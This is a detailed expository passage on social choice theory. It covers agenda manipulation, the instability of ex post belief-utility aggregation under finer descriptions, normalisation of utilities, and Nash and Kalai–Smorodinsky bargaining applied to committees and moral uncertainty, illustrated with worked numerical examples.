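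These experiments did not test translation invariance, because the two versions described different employees, one competent and one incompetent, instead of rewording the same description. Participants may have had a good reason to treat them differently. Bonnefon suggests that people worry more about wrongly denying praise than about wrongly giving it, and more about wrongly giving blame than about wrongly withholding it. It is unclear whether participants reasoned this way deliberately. The favourable version also always came first, so the order may have affected the answers, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

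A committee that chooses its procedure after seeing the votes may be determining the verdict by that choice. If it thinks wrongly condemning someone is worse than wrongly praising them, it can adopt a stricter standard for condemnation before it sees the votes.

### Manipulation through the choice of questions

Whoever sets the agenda can replace questions as well as reword them. Dietrich (2013) imagines a central bank's chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise (*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*). The chair knows that most members disagree, so he replaces that question with two others.

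| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board accepts both new claims, and together they imply that prices will rise. The result of a majority vote on a question doesn't depend on what else is on the agenda, so the chair couldn't have reversed an explicit vote on prices, but he succeeded by preventing one. A simple safeguard is to require a vote on any conclusion the group will act on. The three majority decisions would then contradict one another, but the board would at least see the contradiction.

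Dietrich asks how far a rule can prevent such reversals. He assumes that the rule always gives complete and consistent answers, whatever consistent views the members hold. The table shows what each level of protection requires. In every row except the second, he also assumes that the group adopts any complete position that all its members share.

| What changing the agenda must not reverse | What this requires |
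|---|---|
| Answers to questions on both agendas | A dictator for some agendas, including any that ranks three or more options |
| Those answers and any that follow from them | A dictator or a fixed answer, if there is more than one question |
| Stated or implied answers that every member accepts | The group always adopts some member's complete position, though not always the same member's |
| Answers to questions on both agendas, and all unanimous answers | A dictator for almost every agenda with more than two questions |

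Only the third level in the table leaves much room for ordinary rules. The most common complete position provides this level if a fixed list of voters breaks ties. But the third level forbids some attractive compromises. If everyone ranks an option second, they implicitly agree that it is second best, so the group must rank it second too. Many participants in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment would have put such an option first.

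The exceptions in the last row include *nested* agendas, in which each claim implies the next. Suppose the bank's board votes on whether prices will rise by at most 1 per cent, at most 2 per cent, at most 3 per cent, and so on. If three members expect rises of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 per cent, the majority rejects the first two claims and accepts the rest, as does the member who expects 2.5 per cent. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the median member, so its answers never contradict one another and the chair can't reverse any of them by adding or removing thresholds.

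## Testing whether extra detail reverses the group's choice

Besides rewording a set of questions, a group can describe the same decision in more detail, for instance by splitting "build the plant" into "build it and the euro rises" and "build it and the euro doesn't rise". A more detailed description is a *refinement* if it leaves every individual's valuation of the original options unchanged. Since nobody has changed their mind about those options, the group seems to have no reason to change its choice between them.

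Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, calls a rule *stable* if refinements never change its choice between the original options. He defines a refinement as a finer description that can express everything in the coarser one. Each person must also give the coarse events the same probabilities as before, and the original options the same *expected utilities*. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

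A refinement therefore differs from new information. If a director reads about exchange rates and decides the plant is a bad idea, the board has a good reason to reconsider.

### Two ways to combine beliefs and utilities

*Ex ante aggregation* combines people's overall valuations of each option. If one director values a plant at 1 and another at 3, the board might use the average, 2. *Ex post aggregation* combines everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and everyone's utilities into one set of utilities, then uses both to value the options.

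Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* explains that the ex ante approach uses people's preferences before they learn what happens, and the ex post approach uses their preferences afterward. The two approaches are compatible when everyone uses the same probabilities, as in roulette. They can conflict when people have their own probabilities, as in betting on a horse race.

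The decision analyst Howard Raiffa gave an influential argument for the ex post approach in 1968, and Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008) quote it at length in *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*. Raiffa argued that a manager who consults experts should settle their disagreements about facts separately from their disagreements about values, even if the manager then picks an option that every expert considers worse. In his example, two experts both value one option at 0.8 and another at 0.6, but for opposite reasons. If we average their probabilities and utilities separately, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.75.

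### Two directors and a plant

Hild illustrates refinements with a board deciding whether to build a plant in Europe. Here is a version with numbers, in which not building is worth 0 to both directors.

| | Probability that the euro rises | Value of building if it rises | Value if it doesn't | Overall value of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | 0.9 | 10 | −80 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Director 2 | 0.1 | −80 | 10 | −8 + 9 = 1 |

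If the board considers only "build" and "don't build", both directors value building at 1, so the average is 1 and the board builds. If it also considers the exchange rate and uses ex post aggregation, the average probability of a rise is 0.5. The average value of building is −35 whether or not the euro rises, so the board doesn't build.

Next, the board considers a second event, S, such as a new tariff. In the case where a director's value was −80, that value is now −100 if S happens and +100 if it doesn't. That director gives S a probability of 0.9 in this case, so their expected value is still −80 (−90 + 10). The other director gives S a probability of 0.1 in the same case, and their value is 10 whether or not S happens.

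| State | Probability: director 1, director 2 | Average | Value: director 1, director 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, S | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09 | 10, −100 | −45 |
| Rise, no S | 0.81, 0.01 | 0.41 | 10, 100 | 55 |
| No rise, S | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09 | −100, 10 | −45 |
| No rise, no S | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.41 | 100, 10 | 55 |

The group value is now 0.18 × (−45) + 0.82 × 55 = 37, so the board builds after all. Each director still values building at 1.

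We can add detail in the same way with a third event, T. Each director's +100 becomes +125 if T happens and −125 if it doesn't. That director gives T a probability of 0.9 in this case, while the other gives it 0.1. The group value falls to −44, and the board again decides not to build.

This happens because averaging beliefs and utilities separately gives the same result as averaging four valuations of the option to build. Two are the directors' own, and the other two combine one director's utilities with the other's beliefs.

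| Description | Each director's own valuation | Each mixed valuation | Group value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build or not | 1 | 1 | 1 | Build |
| With the exchange rate | 1 | −71 | −35 | Don't build |
| With S as well | 1 | 73 | 37 | Build |
| With T as well | 1 | −89 | −44 | Don't build |

A refinement keeps only the directors' own valuations fixed, so the mixed valuations can change without limit. They can change only if the directors disagree about the new event. If both had given S a probability of 0.9 in every case, the group value would have stayed at −35.

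To run this test on a real board, we should record each director's overall valuations before asking for details. We then check that each director's detailed answers add up to the same valuations, and ask the director to resolve any mismatch. Otherwise, a reversal might only mean that directors had changed their minds.

### Which rules must be unstable

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) proved in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* that extra detail can reverse a group's preference under ex post aggregation, and that further detail may keep reversing it. They call this *flipping*. In an example from their 2008 chapter, two diners must order the same thing, and both want dessert. The total value of dessert is 12 when the menu gives no details, −8 when the diners consider ice cream and pie separately, and 12 again when they also distinguish chocolate from vanilla ice cream.

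In 2001, Hild proved a more general result in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*. Every ex post rule is unstable, apart from some exceptions, none of which are *Pareto optimal*. An ex post rule is Pareto optimal if the group prefers one outcome to another whenever some members do and no member has the opposite preference. For example, a rule that copies one director's beliefs and utilities is stable, but it isn't Pareto optimal, because it ignores the other director's preference between two outcomes even when the first director is indifferent.

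If a non-exceptional ex post rule also satisfies Hild's version of independence, which the next part explains, some endless series of refinements keeps reversing the group's choice between two options, so adding detail may never settle it. These theorems prove that such cases exist, but do not show how often a real board would meet one.

Flipping is a separate problem from overruling a unanimous preference, which Raiffa accepted. A theorem by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser implies that any ex post rule without a dictator will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Someone who thinks a group should sometimes do so still has to explain why the board should overrule its directors when it considers only the exchange rate, but not when it also considers S.

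The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed another method, *robust aggregation*, which pairs each person's beliefs with each person's utilities. For two directors, this gives the four valuations in the table. A robust rule could judge building by the lowest of the four rather than by their average, but this board's choice would still reverse at the same points, because the lowest valuation goes from 1 to −71, back to 1 and then to −89.

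Hild proves that a stable robust rule must ignore the mixed valuations and is therefore an ex ante rule. He assumes that the rule accepts a wide range of beliefs and utilities and that renaming states, outcomes or options doesn't affect it.

1. Suppose a rule does use the mixed valuations. Then there are two situations in which everyone's own valuations are the same but the group chooses differently.
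2. Hild constructs one finer description that refines both situations. It splits each state and outcome so that ignoring one set of details gives the first situation, and ignoring another set gives the second.
3. A stable rule would have to make the same choice in the finer description as in each of the coarser ones. This is impossible, because the choices in the coarser ones differ.

### Why ex ante rules can be stable

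If the board averages the directors' overall valuations, building is worth 1 at every level of detail. More generally, Hild proves that an ex ante rule is stable if it satisfies his version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's choice from a set of options to depend only on how people value those options.

Unlike Arrow's condition, Hild's also applies when the list of possible options changes. Extra detail adds options to that list, such as building the plant and buying protection against a rise in the euro. The board may still be choosing only between "build" and "don't build". Each director values those two options as before, so Hild's condition requires the board's choice to stay the same.

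The five-voter Borda example shows how the two conditions differ. After C withdrew, B won if the count kept C's place on the ballots, while A won if it struck C out. Arrow's condition doesn't compare these two counts, but Hild's requires them to give the same winner. A Borda count meets his condition if it always awards points only for the available options. C is still a spoiler under this rule, so stability protects the group's choice against changes in description, but not against every change in the available options.

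Many ex ante rules are stable, including any rule that adds up utilities using weights that don't depend on the level of detail. If the board rescales each director's utilities so that the best outcome is always 1 and the worst is 0, the rule may not be stable, because extra detail may reveal better or worse outcomes and so change the weights.

Hild also proves a converse. If an ex ante rule is stable and still works after we remove any of the options, it must satisfy his independence condition. This gives anyone who wants stability a reason to accept that condition.

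### Mongin's theorem and the cost of ex ante aggregation

Ex ante aggregation has a serious problem of its own, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin identified in 1995. He assumed that the group and all its members maximise expected utility, and that the group prefers one option to another if some members do and none prefers the reverse. He also assumed that, for at least one pair of outcomes, everyone agrees which is better. For a group of two, these assumptions can all be true only if the members assign the same probabilities, or have the same utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit.

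For example, suppose director 1 wants a larger office, director 2 wants a new car, and neither cares about the other's prize. Director 1 would rather get the office if the euro rises than if it doesn't. Director 2 is indifferent, so the board should agree with director 1 and must therefore consider a rise more likely than not. Director 2 would rather get the car if the euro doesn't rise, so by the same reasoning the board must consider a rise less likely than not. No single probability satisfies both requirements.

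Hild points out that the conclusion is weaker for larger groups. For example, if one member's probabilities are an average of the others', this can leave some room for members' utilities to differ. But if everyone has different probabilities and nobody's are an average of other people's, Mongin's assumptions require all members to have the same utilities.

A board that averages overall valuations agrees with director 1 about the office and with director 2 about the car. This respects both directors, but no single estimate of how likely the euro is to rise explains both choices. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe this loss of collective rationality as the drawback of the purely ex ante rules that the economist Yves Sprumont developed.

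### When everyone agrees for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2016, written in 1997) argues that a group should not always follow a unanimous preference. People sometimes agree about what to do only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out, which he calls *spurious unanimity*. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a state whose citizens all want it to leave a union. Some want contact with the wider world and others want isolation, and each group thinks that leaving will bring what it wants.

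The directors' agreement is also spurious. In the description that includes only the exchange rate, one director gains 10 and the other loses 80 whichever way the euro moves. Both vote to build because each expects the other to lose. If their utilities are comparable, building the plant is certain to reduce their combined utility by 70.

This seemingly powerful argument for the ex post decision not to build also depends on the level of detail. Once we include S, the directors lose 90 units in total if S happens and gain 110 if it doesn't. The certain loss disappears because director 1's value of −80 reflected that director's belief that S would probably happen, as well as a judgment about what is good or bad. Hild points out that, in general, a utility at one level of detail combines beliefs and utilities at a finer level. An ex post rule is meant to keep beliefs apart from utilities, but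 it can do so only for events included in the description.

It may also be hard to find out what people believe. Pivato and Tchouante note that the value of an outcome can depend on the circumstances in which it happens. A director who bets on the euro rising may think a rise is likely, or may need money more if the euro rises. An ex ante rule avoids this problem because it needs only the director's overall valuations.

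### Is the level of detail a value judgment?

A defender of ex post aggregation could argue that the extra detail matters because the exchange rate revealed that the directors disagreed, which gave the board a good reason to change its decision. But then S gave the board another reason to change, and T gave it yet another. The defender needs a reason to stop at a particular level of detail.

Levi answers that choosing the level may itself be a value judgment. In correspondence with Hild, he also proposed using the level that combines the distinctions each member treats as basic and adds no others.

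Hild replies that people who already disagree about the decision would also have to agree on the level of detail. They might have financial reasons not to, since the level can determine the outcome. It is also unclear how a theory of social welfare could establish which details matter. Choosing the coarsest description that distinguishes the available options is as coherent as choosing the finest one anybody can produce.

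The alternative is to keep adding detail until nothing more can change the group's choice. Hild argues that this won't work. There may be no such level of detail, and if there is, we could not know that we had reached it. Even if we did know, a description that detailed would be too complex to use. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse accept that flipping would stop if the group described everything that anyone might care about, but they think this is beyond human ability.

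Whoever chooses the level of detail can also influence the decision. Hild imagines a secretary who summarises expert reports for a chief executive. If the executive uses an unstable rule, the secretary could stop the plant by mentioning the exchange rate and leaving out S. Hild adds that it is hard to predict which level of detail will produce which choice, and this limits such manipulation.

Levi seems right that an ex post board can't avoid this judgment, but the board should at least fix the level of detail before anybody calculates the result. It could, for example, keep adding detail until the directors agree about the probabilities of all the remaining events they can think of. Adding a new event doesn't change the result of averaging if the directors agree about its probability in every case. This stopping rule gives the directors a reason for their choice of level, but they may still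 have overlooked an event they disagree about.

### Later proposals

Most later researchers have worked on spurious unanimity rather than on flipping. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that a group be required to follow a unanimous preference only if its members agree on the probabilities of the events that preference depends on. They proved that, under this condition, the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. This result supports the kind of averaging that gave −35 for the plant.

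Agreement about probabilities can be misleading. The published version of Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses people who agree only because each has different private information. Suppose a plant needs two permits and has two directors. Each director knows that a different permit is secure and gives the other a 50 per cent chance. Both therefore give the plant a 50 per cent chance of getting both permits, although together they know that it will.

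Dietrich objects that averaged beliefs don't respond properly to new information. In his example, two gentlemen are considering a duel, and not fighting is worth 0. They then learn that the second gentleman doesn't have a superior weapon. If each updates his own beliefs before we average them, the duel is worth −0.19 to the group. If we average their original beliefs and then update the average, it is worth 0.08. The group's decision therefore depends on whether we update or average first.

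Dietrich's alternative is *linear-geometric pooling*. It still combines utilities by a weighted sum, but it combines probabilities by multiplication. For two people with equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The duel is then worth 0.01 in either order. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, no other kind of rule meets all of these conditions:

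- The group maximises expected utility.
- It updates its beliefs by the usual rules of probability.
- Small changes in people's preferences don't cause jumps in the group's preferences.
- The group follows a unanimous preference whenever all members have the same beliefs about everything.

Extra detail can still reverse the group's choice under this method. For the directors, building is worth −35 when we include the exchange rate. When we add S, the two directors' probabilities combine to 0.09 in each of the four states, so each state gets a probability of 0.25 and building is worth 5. Adding T lowers the value to about −26.

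Linear-geometric pooling can also change the probability of an event when we split one of its states. In the duel, the second gentleman can win in two different states. If we merge them, the group's probability that the first gentleman wins falls from 0.504 to 0.5. Averaging doesn't have this problem, so a designer who expects disputes about how to divide up the states may prefer it. A designer who expects frequent new information may still prefer linear-geometric pooling.

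Pivato and Tchouante take a different approach, using events whose probabilities almost everyone can agree on. For example, two people who disagree about whether the euro will rise should still almost agree that the fifth decimal place of next year's exchange rate has a 50 per cent chance of being even. They require the group to follow unanimous preferences only for options that depend on such events, as agreement about the probabilities becomes nearly perfect. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Their condition does not determine the group's beliefs, because they regard the probability of an event as a question for evidence and the weight each person deserves as a question for ethics. Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* reaches a similar result by counting only preferences that remain stable in the long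 run as people learn more.

Under this approach, the board could take its probabilities from an outside forecaster, but that alone would not stop the board's choice from reversing. When the description includes only the exchange rate, building is worth −35 whatever probability the forecaster gives to a rise. When it also includes S, building is worth more than 0 if the forecaster gives S a probability below 0.55 in every case. The result changes because director 1's value of −80 still depends on that director's own opinion about S.

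The directors would have to use the forecaster's probabilities in their own valuations too. If the forecaster gives a rise and S each a probability of 0.5, director 1's value when the euro doesn't rise is 0 instead of −80, and building is worth 5 at every level of detail. If the forecaster gives S a probability of 0.9, building is worth −35 at every level, so the board would reject a plant that both directors want to build based on their own beliefs.

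## Putting people's utilities on a common scale

The board in the last section averaged two directors' utilities, which makes sense only if one unit means the same to both of them. We can't tell whether it does from their preferences alone. A *normalisation* is a rule for putting different people's utilities on a common scale, and which one we choose can determine the result.

### Why utilities have no natural zero or unit

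Suppose Ann likes coffee best, then tea, then water. To measure how strongly she feels, economists ask her to compare tea with lotteries over coffee and water. If we set coffee at 1 and water at 0, and she is indifferent between tea and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of water, then tea is worth 0.7. But the 1 and the 0 are arbitrary. If we had set coffee at 30 and water at −40, tea would be worth 9, and the numbers would describe the same preferences.

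Ann's choices do settle some comparisons. On either scale, the step from tea to coffee is 30 per cent of the step from water to coffee. But we can't tell from her choices how her feelings compare with Bob's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that one person's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as another's for beer over vodka.

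Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should not matter unless something else fixes the scale.

Arrow's impossibility problem remains when people report utilities instead of rankings. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions: the group maximises expected utility, follows unanimous preferences, treats people alike, ignores preferences over unavailable options, and never changes its ranking of the remaining options when one is removed. Most normalisations violate one of the last two conditions.

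### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

*Range normalisation* gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best option a score of 1. Every other option's score is its utility minus the worst option's utility, divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo have the following utilities.

| | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Scaled total without Z | Scaled total with Z |
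|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 |
| Z | −90 | −90 | 0 | | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

If only X and Y are available, X wins by 2 to 1. When we add Z, Y wins by 2.8 to 2, even though all three people prefer Y to Z and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that in 1951 Arrow criticised range normalisation for this kind of failure and called it "extremely unsatisfactory".

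The new result depends on treating the gap between best and worst as equally important to all three people. Adding Z does tell us that Ann and Bob care a tenth as much about getting X instead of Y as about getting X instead of Z, which one could use to defend the result. But we still don't know whether they care less than Cleo does about the choice between X and Y, because Cleo may have mild feelings about everything. The rule also gives Cleo a reason to nominate something that Ann and Bob would hate.

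### Fixing the list of options in advance

*Relative utilitarianism* scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is that the group's preferences may depend on how intense people's preferences are.

Peitler and Schlag distinguish two versions. One scales utilities over the options now available, as in the example, and the other over every option that could arise in the setting. They prove that each version is the only rule that meets its own set of conditions, provided that at least 2*n* + 4 options are possible for *n* people. Both versions let the designer ignore an option if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options. Z doesn't qualify, because Ann and Bob consider it worse than any lottery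 over X and Y.

Scaling over all possible options stops the reversal when Z arrives. It also counts options nobody can choose, which can improve the result. In Pearce's kindergarten case, Peitler and Schlag add imaginary options in which one of the other four children dies. On a scale that includes their own deaths, one toy is worth almost nothing to each of the four, so the rule picks the option that saves the fifth child.

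The choice of what to put on the list is now the arbitrary one. X wins if the list contains only X and Y, but adding Z makes Y win, even when Z is unavailable. Peitler and Schlag similarly object to a rule of Sprumont's that takes the relevant outcomes as given, because a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing those outcomes to suit it. Peitler and Schlag's own rule is less vulnerable to this, but someone still has to decide what counts as possible, and it is usually easy to imagine something worse than Z.

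A fixed list also doesn't stop a change of opinion about one option from affecting others. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example in which one person's scaled utilities for three options are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option wins by 1.33 to 1. If the first person raises the second option's utility from 0 to 1/2, the second option wins by 1.5 to 1.33, although both people rank those two options as before. This violates Arrow's independence condition, but the new result may reflect a real change in how strongly the first person feels.

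Gonczarowski and Segev use a principle to shorten the list. They measure each person's range only over the *Pareto frontier*, which contains the options and lotteries for which no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Z isn't on the frontier, so X wins by 2 to 1 whether or not Z is on the list.

This handles hopeless options well but has a sharp cutoff. If Cleo valued Z at 10, the same as Y, Z would still be off the frontier. If she valued it at 10.01, Z would be her favourite and so on the frontier, and Y would beat X by about 2.8 to 2. A difference of 0.01 in how Cleo values Z would therefore change the winner, even though Z still has no chance of winning.

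### Giving everyone the same variance

Range normalisation uses only the two extremes of each person's utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that this gives too much influence to anyone who rates most options near one extreme or the other. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same structure because each theory values options in its own units. The weight of each theory is the person's *credence* in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true.

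In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. After range normalisation, a lie is as bad on the strict theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the strict theory were 0.000001 per cent.

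One proposal is to equalise *variance*, the average squared distance of a person's or theory's utilities from their mean, instead of range. A strict theory that puts every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so equalising variance gives it less influence than equalising range would.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument for variance starts from a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence on the choice. The further a theory is from this uniform one, the more influence it has. If we measure the distance in a straight line, giving theories equal influence means giving them equal variance. But if we measure it by the largest single gap, the same argument supports range normalisation. They consider straight-line distance more natural but admit that it isn't obviously correct. They also support variance with a second argument, based on how much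 a slight increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standard.

To equalise variance, we must also decide how much each option counts towards the average. Suppose that X and Y count equally and Z counts for less. The table shows how strongly each person prefers X to Y, or Y to X, once we have equalised variance.

| Weight of Z | Ann and Bob, for X | Cleo, for Y | Winner |
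|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.20 each, 2.39 in total | 2.00 | X |
| 1% | 0.94 each, 1.87 in total | 2.00 | Y |

This is better than range normalisation in one respect, since a far-fetched option with a tiny weight has little effect. But somebody has to choose the weights, and here the winner depends on half a percentage point of weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's credences, before seeing any evidence, about which options will come up. Group members may have different credences, so the group would have to settle on one set.

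Counting every listed option equally isn't neutral either, because it makes duplicates matter. If the list contains Z and 50 identical versions each of X and Y, a version of Y wins. With 100 versions of each, a version of X wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that duplicates can change the result under variance normalisation but not under range normalisation.

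The post describes the same contrast for irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose someone plans what to do in each possible situation, and we split one situation into two equally likely ones that differ only in ink colour. The plan can now specify a different action for each colour. In some plans, a good action for one colour is partly offset by a bad action for the other, which halves that situation's contribution to the variance but leaves the range unchanged.

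Both methods also need a scale that stays fixed from one decision to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that rescaling over the available options each time can bring back Condorcet's cycle. Suppose someone has 0.4 credence in a theory that ranks C, B, A; 0.3 in one that ranks A, C, B; and 0.3 in one that ranks B, A, C. When only two options are available, rescaling removes all information about intensity, so the choice becomes a vote weighted by credence. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer one scale for all decisions, although they accept that it is much harder to use.

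### Using evidence from outside the preferences

Sometimes we know how people's utilities compare, as well as their preferences. If one unit means the same to Ann, Bob and Cleo, X wins 20 to 10, and Z, with a score of −180, does not change the result. Rescaling one person's utilities would then misrepresent the facts, so the difference would matter.

It is hard to find something that has the same value for everyone. Gonczarowski and Segev note that studies of traffic can add up drivers' losses because they measure every loss in minutes. A minute is a reasonable unit for planning roads, but a minute's delay matters more to someone rushing to hospital than to someone out for a drive. A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes giving one dollar the same value on every theory. This may go badly wrong for theories on which dollars don't matter, as is acknowledged in the discussion.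 Giving a dollar the same value for every person would favour the rich. If Cleo would pay 1,000 dollars to get her way and Ann would pay only 10, Cleo may just have more money.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show how much the choice of anchor can matter. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. We could assume the two theories give equal weight to improvements in a world with one person. But in a world of 8 billion people, one extra unit of well-being raises the total by one unit and the average by only one eight-billionth, so total utilitarianism would determine almost every choice. If we match the theories at an enormous population instead, average utilitarianism determines almost every choice. Outside evidence is still the best remedy when available, but the designer should explain why the chosen unit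 means about the same to everyone affected.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a method in 1950 that needs no common scale. It imagines people bargaining over the options, including lotteries. The *disagreement point*, *d*, is what happens if they fail to agree. For two people, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the option *a* that leaves neither of them worse off than *d* and maximises

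(*u*₁(*a*) − *u*₁(*d*)) × (*u*₂(*a*) − *u*₂(*d*)).

Each bracket is one person's gain over the disagreement point. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities leaves the gains unchanged, because the 5 cancels out. Multiplying those utilities by 10 makes every option's product ten times as large, so the same option still has the largest product. With more people, we multiply everyone's gains together.

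*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four conditions that only this solution satisfies. Rescaling utilities must not change the result. No available option may be better than the chosen one for someone and worse for nobody. People in identical positions must get the same utility. Removing an option that wasn't chosen, while holding the disagreement point fixed, must not change the result. This last condition is a form of the deletion test. Bargaining theorists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is different from Arrow's condition of the same name.

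Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo would all be at 0 if they failed to agree. Cleo gains nothing from X, and Ann and Bob gain nothing from Y, so the product of the three gains is 0 under either option. The solution, which maximizes this product, is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Y. It gives Ann and Bob 6.7 units each and Cleo 3.3. Adding Z as an option doesn't change this.

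But if failing to agree would lead to Z, the solution is Y with certainty. Ann and Bob then gain 90 each from Y, and Cleo gains 10. The product of these gains is 81,000, and no lottery has a larger one. Cleo has a strong position because Z is no worse for her than X. In a real negotiation, this describes her bargaining power, which need not be fair. When the bargaining is imaginary, someone has to choose the disagreement point, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of scale.

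### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain over the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change the fraction, so this solution needs no common scale either.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails Nash's independence condition, because removing options that nobody was going to choose can change its result. Suppose two people divide 10 units and both get nothing if they disagree. Both this solution and Nash's give them 5 each. If divisions that give person 2 more than 5 are ruled out, the equal split is still available, and Nash's solution still selects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each person could get, which is now 10 for person 1 and 5 for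 person 2, so it gives them 6.7 and 3.3.

In return, the solution satisfies a *monotonicity* condition: if new options raise the most that one person can get at every level of the other's utility, that person must not end up worse off. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two people can choose among three options worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or lotteries over them, and that each gets 0 if they disagree. Both solutions pick (75, 75). Now add an option worth (100, 70). Person 2 can get at least as much as before whatever person 1 gets, but Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), so person 2 loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses a lottery that gives each person about 77.

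A designer who fears that someone will add or remove options strategically has reason to prefer Nash's solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution suits a group whose members think their best possible outcome gives them some claim. If the disagreement point is fixed, options like Z can't affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because they never raise anyone's maximum.

### Irrelevant options when moral theories bargain

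*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the bargainers, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it. Listing one theory as two identical ones makes no difference if we divide the credence between them, since *x*^0.2 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.5.

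They doubt that Nash's independence condition is essential, because a bargainer's best available outcome may reasonably affect what that bargainer can expect. They find a weaker condition more compelling, namely that adding or removing an option off the Pareto frontier must not change the choice. In their example, Abdullah is choosing between four grant applications and divides his credence between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

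| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

The rat research is no better than the leaflets on either theory and much worse on one, so it should make no difference whether anyone applied to do it. But suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and he uses range normalisation. Without the rat research, eradicating the disease wins with a score of 1.4, against 1 each for the cash and the leaflets. Adding the rat research makes the cash win, with 1.86 against 1.83 for eradicating the disease.

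Nash's solution makes the same switch if the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its worst available option. Without the rat research, the product of the gains is 5 × 9 = 45 for the disease and 0 for the cash. With the rat research, the products are 65 × 9 = 585 and 60 × 10 = 600. (Raising every gain to the same power doesn't change which product is larger.) Choosing each theory's worst option only from the Pareto frontier prevents the switch under either method, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge the two methods roughly equal on this test.

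They think Nash's solution handles compromise worse. Suppose a donor splits his credence equally between a theory that favours a poverty charity and one that favours an animal charity, and both theories value each dollar equally. Under Nash's solution, dividing the money equally is optimal, but so is tossing a coin for the whole amount. Most people who want to divide their donations would not accept the coin toss instead.

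### One decision at a time or all at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection is the *problem of small worlds*. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table lists the utilitarian value of each combination first.

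| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian theory, the donation matters 19 times as much as the choice about killing, and on the common-sense theory the ratio is reversed.

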